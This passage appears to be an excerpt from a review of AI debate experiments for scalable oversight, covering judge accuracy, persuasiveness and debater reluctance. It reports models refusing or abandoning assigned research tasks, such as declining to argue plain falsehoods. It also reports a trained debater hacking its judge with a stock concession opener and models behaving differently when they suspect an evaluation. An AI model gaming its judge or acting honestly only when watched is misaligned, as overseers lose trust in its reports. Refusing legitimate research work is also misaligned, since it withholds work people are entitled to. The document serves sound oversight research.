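Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories and changed those two conditions. Their judges saw only what the debaters said and quoted, not the story itself. The judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

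In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. A consultant, the single adviser in the baseline, had twice as much space. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who said 50-50 at once would score −1, while one who ended 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3.

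| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score | New quoted characters per round | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 362 | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 402 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 127 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 169 | 4.2 |

Debate beat consultancy by ten percentage points when the debaters were human, but fell two points behind it when they were GPT-4. The judges were human throughout, so GPT-4 replaced only the debaters. Human debate was also the only setting in which the average judge scored better, under the rule used to score judges, than they would have by answering 50-50 at the start.

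GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a good debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. For engagement with the opponent's arguments, judges gave it 1.6 on a five-point scale and gave the humans 2.5. The judge gains little from a second speaker if the honest side doesn't produce the decisive passage or attack the other side's claims.

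GPT-4 was also a poor liar, which made consultancy look better than it should. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 in clumsy lies, or got it to make the case for the other answer. They add that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a worse liar, and that they may not have found the best prompt. Irving and Askell had worried that human debaters would lie badly, but on this task people lied much better than the model.

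The samples are small enough that the difference between the human and GPT-4 results could be due to chance. The ten-point gain with human debaters was only just significant (p = 0.04). For GPT-4, a rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a 95% margin of about 13 points either way, so a benefit as large as the human one is barely compatible with the data. The mix of participants had also changed by the time Michael and colleagues added consultancy and the GPT-4 sessions, in the last months of data collection, though they ran partial checks for this.

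The study also doesn't measure how much the arguing contributed. It had no condition in which judges saw only quotations, the best condition in the first study by Parrish and colleagues. The amount of evidence can't fully explain debate's ten-point advantage, because human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters and their judges still did worse. But debaters on two sides also choose different passages, so some of the advantage may come from seeing evidence for both answers rather than from the exchange of objections.

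Michael and colleagues expect the advantage of debate to grow as debaters become more skilled. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence, which better debaters should do less often. In 52% of the human consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and better consultants should hide evidence more successfully. But the judge got only about two dozen debates wrong, and dishonest debaters would improve too. The researchers acknowledge that their students may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

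### Models that out-persuade champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than elite human debaters in text conversations about policy. For this kind of argument, a good human debater is no longer the standard that a model falls short of, as it was reasonable to assume in 2023. The study recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours on UK policy issues of their choice. Each debater then chatted by text with members of the public, who rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

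Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed, the difference between it and the coached debaters was zero. Without those limits, the AI had replied almost instantly and with 294 words on average, against 54 for the debaters.

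The advantage therefore seems to come largely from the number of claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unconstrained and 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

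This is bad news for a supervisor, but it concerns consultancy, since one speaker argued for an assigned position and nobody with equal knowledge was there to object. A current model in the consultant's role could be much harder to resist than GPT-4 was in 2023, which would make the comparison with debate fairer. An opponent might point out the false claims that listeners miss, but it might also run out of space while answering 37 of them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. Debate protocols usually limit both sides to the same short length, which would remove much of the advantage the AI had over people.

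Evidence from debates with an opponent is more modest. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2% of the time, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. It performed as well as good human debaters, and current models are much more capable. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a team of language-model agents that prepares debate cases. Human debate coaches preferred these cases to human-written ones, but preparing a case is only part of a debate.

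Results about who argues better also depend partly on the audience. *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, by a debater and judge, describes an earlier match in which a human champion gave fewer facts than the machine but framed and structured them better, and in the writer's view easily outclassed it. Members of the public in a chat seem to have responded instead to the number of claims.

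So researchers can no longer safely dismiss simulated debates as uninformative on the grounds that models argue worse than people. Debates between humans may now understate what a one-sided adviser can do. But the policy questions had no correct answer, and nobody had to defend a statement they knew to be false, find the decisive line in a hidden text or locate an error in a long proof. The champions lost on speed and volume, while the debate proposal depends on skill at finding flaws.

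Michael and colleagues predicted that better debaters would improve debate but worsen consultancy, based on only two levels of skill, GPT-4 and a group of students. With models, researchers can test many more levels by making the same debater more or less persuasive while keeping the hidden story fixed. Others were running that experiment within months of the New York study.

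## More persuasive debaters and hidden passages

Two projects soon measured how a judge's accuracy changes as model debaters become more persuasive. In both, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The first, at Anthropic, made debaters more persuasive but found no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. The second, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), found that judges became more accurate. This is the best-known positive result from debates between models, and the paper won a Best Paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The models in both projects are now several generations old. Later experiments have confirmed that debate helps a judge who can't see the text, but found a weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

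### Claude 2 as debater and judge

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, investigated whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore cut the debate to a single turn, in which each debater argued its side without seeing the other's argument and tried to answer likely objections in advance.

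The questions came from QuALITY, the collection of long texts and comprehension questions that Parrish and Michael had also used. Software checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

One model learned through reinforcement learning to argue both sides of 1,586 questions. Its reward was the judge's score for the answer it defended minus the score for the other answer. Meanwhile, the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge was right 73.1% of the time before training and 77.7% after 50 steps. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. These figures pool debaters of all strengths, so the improvement seems to come from training the judge.

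The debaters won more often after training, and even more often when they could pick the best of several samples. But the judge was not clearly more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. Radhakrishnan thought this probably reflected the limits of the models. When one debater was more skilled, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side that debater argued.

In early runs with an untrained judge, the debater also learned to begin every argument for a false answer by conceding that the right answer might look correct "at first glance". It did this because the judge favored arguments that opened this way. This is a small case of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The problem went away once the judge was trained alongside the debater.

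### The debates of Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues brought back the exchange of arguments. Their debates had three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words in total in either format.

They used only science fiction stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to know. They also kept only hard questions, which every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly but fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds had. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Apart from the assigned answer, both received the same prompt, with instructions to make their case in the first round, attack the opponent's in the second and reply to criticism in the third. Without these instructions, the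 debaters often just repeated themselves.

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the main judge and also tried Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. Model judges tend to favour longer arguments and answers in a particular position, so they strictly enforced the word limits and showed the judge every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped. They also hired 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well.

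### Raising and measuring persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mainly by using best-of-N. A debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge could not see the story, estimated how likely each version was to convince a judge if the opponent said only that its own answer was best. The version with the highest estimate went into the debate. In another method, a second model criticised a draft and the debater revised it, but this raised persuasiveness less. Khan and colleagues did not train the debaters to win, although Quanta Magazine reported that they had.

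Khan and colleagues combined these methods with four models to create 20 debaters of different strengths. They ran a tournament between the debaters and calculated Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10<sup>(E₂ − E₁)/400</sup>). Claude 2.1 with a single sample was assigned a rating of 0. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 samples averaged 141 across the model judges, so it should beat Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates. Calculating the ratings doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, so developers could use them on questions they can't answer themselves.

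Khan and colleagues then gave each debater two ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When two copies of the same debater debated each other on 400 new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher overall rating.

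Copies of the more persuasive debater argued both sides, so their improvements could have cancelled out. The judge benefited because the extra skill helped the honest side more.

With consultants, the effect was reversed. As Khan and colleagues selected for persuasiveness, consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, and the judge became less accurate. Michael and colleagues had predicted both trends. The same selection method favored wrong answers when a consultant was alone with the judge but right answers when debaters faced an opponent, which is good evidence that the opponent matters.

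### How accurate the judges were

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | With the story in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89%, from an earlier study |

In experiments where GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants chose from 16 samples, debate closed about 60% of the model judge's gap between guessing from the question alone and reading the story. Human judges did nearly as well as people who had read the story, though Khan and colleagues expected readers to score above 89% on their selection of questions. Letting the judge question the debaters did not help.

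Human judges most often got debates wrong because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, which accounted for 67% of their errors. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judges had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human debaters.

But in that earlier study, GPT-4 debaters had done no better than GPT-4 consultants. Persuasiveness doesn't seem to explain the difference, because debate already beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, which used the same version of GPT-4 as the New York group and no best-of-N. The prompts and the debate rules are more likely explanations, or the earlier samples may have been too small to show the benefit.

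Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, also got good results without selecting for persuasiveness. He ran the published code for about $60, using GPT-4 Turbo in every role and one sample per argument. On 40 questions, the judge was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it could read the story. His table lists 57.5% for consultancy, but his counts of right and wrong verdicts work out to 65%. With so few questions, 82.5% is not reliably different from the 76% that Khan and colleagues measured with 16 samples. Still, the result suggests that most of the benefit of debate on these stories was available without any optimisation.

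### From the data to the title

The "more truthful answers" in the title are the judge's verdicts. The debaters did not become more truthful, since half of them were told to argue for a false answer.

The title also states a general rule, but the data cover a limited range of persuasiveness. At the top of that range, selecting from more samples had stopped helping, as GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples won 50.5% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with 32. Best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model would have written anyway, whereas a trained debater could learn new ways to mislead the judge, as Radhakrishnan's did. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about debaters far more persuasive than these, and Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence about optimal play.

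*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also used hidden stories, and started with 35 debating prompts in seven styles, including rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts competed for 20 generations, and in each generation a model wrote new variants of the winners. Ratings and accuracy were again closely correlated (r = 0.89), but this figure comes from a small model and ten questions, and one of the seven styles was deliberately kept bad. Prompts selected for persuasion also did at least as well on new questions as prompts selected for helping the judge find the truth. However, in the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, rational argument led early and deception overtook it in the last two generations, so the most persuasive prompts may no longer be the most accurate if the competition continues for long enough.

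The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is less certain for human judges. When Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, human judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results, even though the gap between their ratings was larger than the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and the better of the two. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and models. In their trials with GPT-4 models, human accuracy in debates without judge questions was between 86% and 92%, with or without best-of-N. The trials used different questions, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

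The checked quotations may also explain part of the correlation. They help the honest debater, because the judge can tell when a dishonest one makes up a passage. Within each model family, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, so their judges also saw more of the story's actual text.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by removing parts of the debate. GPT-4-Turbo was a less accurate judge when it saw arguments without quotations and most accurate when it saw quotations without arguments, so the debaters' own words helped the dishonest side on balance. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done best with excerpts alone. These results suggest that judges benefited more from the evidence than from the reasoning about it. The debate could still have been useful, because two opponents had chosen the quotations and a single liar would have left out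 the most damaging ones. Longer debates did not help either, since the model judges did best after one or two rounds and the weaker ones got worse after that.

At first, the model judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, so Khan and colleagues had to rewrite its instructions. A genuine quotation can also support a lie. In one debate that Radhakrishnan published, the question was where a character called Dan took his companion. The correct answer was a prison. The dishonest debater quoted real lines in which Dan finds the address of a company called "Time, Incorporated", then claimed that the two had landed at a time machine factory. The honest debater quoted the best evidence for the prison, a passage about flying through a barred door. The software failed to match this quotation to the text and marked it as unverified, so the judge had instructions to distrust it.

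Later work supports the finding that debate beats consultancy more strongly than the title's claim that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers. In three tasks where Kenton and colleagues hid the text from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except the weakest. More persuasive debaters again led to more accurate judges, but the effect was smaller, and the advantage of arguing for the right answer did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill. Choosing from four samples raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. However, the debater model chose the samples in this study, whereas a stand-in for the judge chose them in the earlier one, and the ratings came from opening arguments alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat consultancy with human judges,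 who assessed claims about COVID-19.

### Is a hidden text a fair model of superior ability?

Khan and colleagues defend the hidden story as a way to create experts and non-experts with the models they had. Because the judge can't read the story, it has to rely on what the debaters say. If it had the same information as they do, it could ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge. Hiding the story also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge. Weaker models were bad at weighing arguments, so if they judged a debate between strong models and it failed, that might show only that the judge couldn't follow it. A long story also contains material that seems to support either answer, which the dishonest debater can use. Making a wrong answer look convincing is much harder in mathematics, for instance.

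Khan and colleagues also had a practical reason for using a hidden text. They report that they first tried debates without one, which did not help the judge on most tests, and they suspect that the models were not yet good enough. They therefore recommended the hidden-text test partly because debate worked on it, so we can learn little from their success about how often debate would work elsewhere. Radhakrishnan had made a similar choice. He expected gaps in ability to be more relevant in the long run, but thought that gaps in information might have similar dynamics and would be easier to study with the models of the time.

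Irving told Quanta Magazine that researchers should ask in what respect the debaters know more than the judge. In hidden-passage debates, they know the contents of a text. This is a good model of an AI system that has read a huge codebase or months of server logs for a supervisor who lacks the time to read them but would understand any page. The model is poor when the supervisor couldn't follow the AI system's reasoning even with all the material at hand.

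Showing a judge the hidden text can close the gap with the debaters, but someone who can't follow a difficult proof doesn't become an expert by seeing every line of it. Michael and colleagues point out that in an endless debate, the debaters could reveal the whole story and the judge would then know as much as they do. For this reason, they penalized judges slightly for each extra round. Kenton and colleagues call the judge in hidden-text experiments "artificially" limited. Every judge in their study, even the weakest, did best when it read the article itself. Debate is useful in such cases only if reading everything is impossible or impractical. Carro and colleagues avoided hidden texts so that the debaters' advantage could include other abilities, such as persuasion.

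A hidden text also makes direct answering an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who can't read the story gains from hearing almost anything about it. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were 18 percentage points more accurate with a consultant than without one, even though the consultant lied half the time. Comparing debate with consultancy is more informative. Adding a second debater raised accuracy by 10 points for human judges and 22 for GPT-4-Turbo.

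Real expertise also doesn't always come with a text to quote, and Khan and colleagues note that a model may know things from its training that no specific source can easily confirm. They expect useful debates to rely on evidence the judge can check, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a consistent story in which the wrong answer is true, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell.

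## Debaters told to defend a falsehood

Tests of debate need a dishonest debater that tries to win, including by inventing stories to mislead the judge. Chat models are an odd choice for this role because they are trained to be honest, which Michael and colleagues suspected was why GPT-4 lied clumsily. If the dishonest debater argues badly or gives up, the honest one wins, which can be mistaken for evidence that lies are hard to defend.

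A researcher can't tell from the transcripts which explanation is right. Michael and colleagues, who worried that their human liars had given up too easily, explain that to spot a dishonest debater's mistake, a researcher has to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

### How a liar who gives up raises the score

Suppose a judge is right in 60% of debates when the debater on the false side makes a real effort. In a test of 100 debates, that debater gives up in 30, and the judge gets all 30 right. The judge also gets 42 of the other 70 right, so the measured accuracy is 72%, although accuracy against a real effort is still 60%. In general, if the debater gives up in a share c of debates, the judge gets all of those right, and the judge's accuracy against a real effort is a, then the measured accuracy is c + (1 − c)a.

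Khan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a debater assigned the false answer always gives up. The judge then scores 100%, but the protocol is useless on questions where nobody has an answer key and the model doesn't know the answer, because the model can't tell when to give up.

The score for direct answering does not change, so all 12 extra points look like a benefit of debate. If the judge alone would score 58%, a real gain of 2 points appears as a gain of 14. The effect on how debate compares with consultancy is harder to predict. Every debate has a false side but only half of consultancies do, so the same rate of giving up affects twice as many debates as consultancies. But a consultant who lies well has no opponent to expose the lie, so the judge's accuracy rises more each time such a consultant gives up.

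Excluding the debates with concessions brings the figure in the example back to 60%. But models probably concede most often on the most obvious falsehoods, so the remaining debates would be harder to judge than average and the corrected figure might be too low. Counting concessions also misses debaters that stick to their answer but argue for it weakly.

### Debates that models abandoned or refused

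Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when defending the wrong answer. The problem was worst on tests such as MMLU, where a debater might have to construct a proof of something false. Debaters conceded or admitted to errors they had put into the proof to reach the assigned answer. Changing the prompts didn't fix this. Opponents who give up should have made the judge's task easier, so these concessions make the failure to get debate working on most of these tests more significant.

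Concessions were rarer on the science fiction stories, but rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led it to concede on another 3% of the questions. Having a second model criticise each draft made the problem worse, because the critic could ask for support that a false answer didn't have. Debaters on the false side were also more likely to mention the critique in their arguments. The judge could have used this to identify who was lying, so the researchers discarded arguments containing the word "critique". They advise others to tune debaters for their win rate across both sides, because tuning for judge accuracy may favour a prompt that makes debaters concede when they are assigned the false answer.

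The most vivid examples come from Mester's *Arguing for the Truth*, a small project in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 questions. Half came from MMLU and half from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a Wikipedia article. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the debates without seeing the articles. Each debate ran twice, with the models' roles swapped the second time. The prompt described each model as a skilled debater in the BoolQ debates and as an expert in the subject, such as a mathematician, in the MMLU debates.

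In several of the mathematics and physics debates, debaters abandoned their assigned answers. Some admitted they were wrong and proposed working out the answer with their opponent. One wrote that it "must uphold mathematical truth". The expert roles may have encouraged this, but Mester didn't try the same questions with the plainer prompt, so the subject matter could equally be responsible.

Both models won more often with the right answer than with the wrong one. The gap was about 19 percentage points for Gemini on MMLU and only 0.3 points for Claude on BoolQ. We would expect this if debaters give up more on technical questions, but with 25 questions in each set, even a 19-point gap could easily be due to chance.

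Judge accuracy was nonetheless lower than in earlier studies. A concession raises accuracy only if the judge uses it and the other debater keeps to the right answer, and neither was guaranteed. Sometimes both debaters switched answers, occasionally to ones that weren't among the options. In six BoolQ debates, the judge chose "True" and then named the debater arguing for "False" as the winner.

Mester saw some promise in the debaters' willingness to put accuracy ahead of their assignment. But this willingness probably comes from how developers train chat models, not from debate, so it is weak evidence of how debaters would behave after being trained to win.

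For a course project in 2024, Grant planned to find out how much more capable debaters could be than the judge before debate stopped working, for instance by testing whether a strong model could convince GPT-3.5 that London is the capital of France. The models refused to argue against plain facts, so Grant dropped the experiment and instead released the debating tool, a public website for debates between language models. Grant doesn't report how many models refused or which prompts they received. Other researchers have had models defend thousands of false answers, so refusal probably depends on how blatant the falsehood is. If researchers drop the questions that models refuse, they lose the cases that would show whether a very persuasive debater can make a judge believe something absurd.

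### Debaters that know it is a test

In one of Mester's debates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a note to a "human evaluator". It wrote "I understand I was instructed to maintain my position", but said it had to acknowledge a definite mathematical error. Mester treats this as situational awareness, meaning that a model recognises that it is an AI system under evaluation. The worry is that such a model could act honestly because it expects approval, and deceive its supervisors when it would benefit from doing so.

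The note is weak evidence of anything so strategic, because the model had already been told in its prompts that it was in a debate. More notably, the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model was addressing somebody outside the debate. A debater that does this is no longer trying to persuade the judge, and its behaviour shows little about how it would argue if it were trying to win.

If models lie less willingly when they suspect a test, simulated debates will make honesty look stronger than it would be in real use. Mester didn't compare debates in which the models seemed to suspect a test with those in which they didn't, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan proposed a test that would not depend on the models' goodwill. Researchers would assume that the debaters are already scheming against them and check whether debate still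 works.

### Arguing against measured beliefs

These cases don't show whether a debater that stays on its assigned side argues less well when it disagrees with that side. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) by measuring the models' beliefs before the debates began. They argue that defending a false answer isn't lying unless the debater thinks it is false. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer can defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. If the opponent is a copy of the same model, it has to argue against its own belief, and its reluctance makes the judge's accuracy look too low.

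Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each of four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped any that led a model to change its answer, leaving 145. They admit that consistency is a fairly weak measure of belief.

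The models then debated each other over three rounds, each arguing both for and against its own belief. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged, with instructions to be objective. When both sides wrote at the same time, o3 had the highest Elo rating at 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 13, GPT-4o at −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88. All four models were rated more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. The same was true in consultancy.

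The gap varied between models. In debates where the speakers took turns, o3 was rated about 100 points above Claude Sonnet 4, enough to win roughly 64% of their debates. But when each argued for its own belief, their ratings were nearly the same. Most of Claude's deficit came from debates in which it argued against its belief. A tournament that doesn't separate these cases may rank a model as a weak debater when it mainly does worse at arguing against its beliefs.

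Another explanation for the advantage is that the judge may have agreed with the debaters. In the simultaneous debates, the judge reached the same verdict on a given question 84.5% of the time on average, although the debaters and the order of their arguments changed. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own views mattered a lot, but they didn't measure those views. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared most of the debaters' moral opinions, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too. Shared beliefs would also favour the honest side on factual questions, but researchers could detect this by having the judge answer without a debate, because it would already get those questions right.

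Another result counts against the idea that models argue half-heartedly when they disagree with their side. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. It also judged them slightly more combative, picking them as the less attacking of the pair only 46% of the time.

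Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as some research on people has found, but they doubt that this carries over to AI systems. An unpopular conclusion may also need more support. Either way, a debater that writes the better argument and still loses doesn't seem to be holding back. The judge's own opinion explains why the better argument loses more readily than the debater's reluctance does, though it doesn't easily explain why Claude's gap was so much larger than o3's. The ratings come from a single model, which may be biased and could not check whether the evidence in the arguments was real.

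Carro and colleagues read their findings as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That seems too strong, because the questions had no correct answers, so the study couldn't measure judge accuracy, and the models hadn't been trained to debate. The researchers also cite evidence that people find lying easier with practice.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell debaters not to concede. Carro and colleagues told every debater in every round that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon your stance". Khan and colleagues repeated the assigned answer when asking for a revision, and told the debater to ignore any criticism that would weaken its case. These instructions prevent some open concessions, but a debater can obey them and still argue badly, in which case the bias remains and is harder to detect. A strict ban also stops a debater from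 granting a minor point that it would be foolish to contest.

Telling only the false side to deceive would be a mistake. Khan and colleagues warn that models give up more often when they know their answer is wrong, and that different prompts can cause differences in style that reveal which debater is lying. Both effects would raise the judge's score. It would also be impossible to assign the prompts on questions where nobody knows the answer.

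Some researchers assume that debaters told to defend a falsehood will try to. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this assumption among its limitations. In its debates on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not. This result is encouraging if the debaters were doing their best, but less so if the more capable ones were no more willing to mislead.

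Another remedy is to choose wrong answers that a debater can plausibly defend. Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers for their story questions, which reduced concessions. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues instead paired the right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, which is often easier to reject. That probably raises the judge's accuracy both with and without a debate. However, using tempting answers limits the test to subjects where a good case for the wrong answer exists.

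Researchers can also let a debater choose its side, so that it doesn't have to argue against its belief. But the debater may choose the side it expects the judge to prefer. Carro and colleagues described to each model a judge whose personality clashed with the model's beliefs, such as a vindictive judge for a model that rejected revenge, and then asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but rarely switched when they weren't given the description.

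Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer that the same model gives when simply asked the question, and its opponent defends the other answer. This moves the reluctance to the opponent, which has to argue against the model's own answer. When the first debater was right, the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy, and might have been misled more often by an opponent that argued harder. When the first debater was wrong, the judge did much better than in open consultancy, even though the opponent was defending an answer the model had rejected. The second result is therefore more convincing. However, capable models answer only a minority of questions wrongly, so researchers need many debates to collect enough of these cases.

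Khan and colleagues suggest using "helpful-only" models, which developers have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, though outside researchers can rarely get access to them. Khan and colleagues' own selection of persuasive arguments may have removed part of the handicap that honesty training creates. They think selection helped consultants defending wrong answers most because this training had left them with the most room to improve. If so, consultancy accuracy fell partly because these consultants were overcoming the handicap. The handicap also makes the debate result look stronger, because selection helped honest debaters more even though dishonest debaters had more room to improve.

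Training debaters to win is the most direct way to deal with reluctance, since a debater that gives up earns less reward. Radhakrishnan first checked that Claude 2 would make a reasonable case for wrong answers, then trained it on the judge's verdicts. He read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and the debater seemed to get better with training at finding the best evidence for whichever answer it had. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise makes each model defend the right answer exactly half the time, as a stand-in for a model with bad intentions. Such training takes far more resources than prompting and produces a model practised at defending falsehoods. It also gives the debater a reason to exploit the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues had to deal with this problem in 2026 when they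 trained debaters against a weaker, fixed judge.

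## Weaker models as judges of mathematics, code and logic

When a judge can see everything the debaters see, the debaters can only help the judge make better use of that information. For example, a weak judge may fail to find the faulty line in a program but recognise the fault once a debater points to it. The debate proposal relies on this kind of help, and since 2024 researchers have tested it by using a weaker language model in place of the human judge. Debate has usually beaten consultancy in these tests, but it has often done no better than letting the judge work alone. The clearest gains come from a format in which a second model checks an answer without having to oppose it.

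### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad study of this kind in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks used articles that only the debaters could see. In the other six, the judge and the debaters had the same material. One of those six used images, and the other five covered general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), very hard science questions (GPQA), school mathematics and logic puzzles.

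Every question came with two answers. In the mathematics task, the answers were short Python programs, only one of which computed the right number. In the logic task, each puzzle consisted of a list of facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and a question about whether a conclusion followed from them. The right answer was a sound chain of reasoning, and the researchers made the wrong one by swapping "is" and "is not".

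Gemini Pro 1.5 argued every side in the main tests, and four models judged. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Whether it also beat direct answering depended on the judge:

| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, roughly equal to GPT-3.5 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
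| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | less accurate |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the two middle judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no disadvantage to make up. That is reasonable, but only one of those two judges shows a benefit, and a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when researchers have tested four judges. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone matters more than comparing it with consultancy, because a supervisor who is just as accurate alone gains nothing from a debate.

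The wrong verdicts came mainly from the judge's reasoning rather than the debaters' arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, half of them on logic and half on TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge had failed to use the point. The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer.

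Two common prompting methods didn't make the judges more accurate. Six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge who reasons for itself ignores better reasoning from the debaters. They also point out that developers tune chat models to answer questions rather than to weigh arguments, so training on debates might improve judges. All four judges are now several generations old, and the mixed results may not hold for current models.

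### Letting the adviser choose

Debate beat consultancy more consistently than it beat any other baseline. A few months earlier, Roger (2024) had argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should replace consultancy with a harder baseline, in which the adviser chooses which side to argue.

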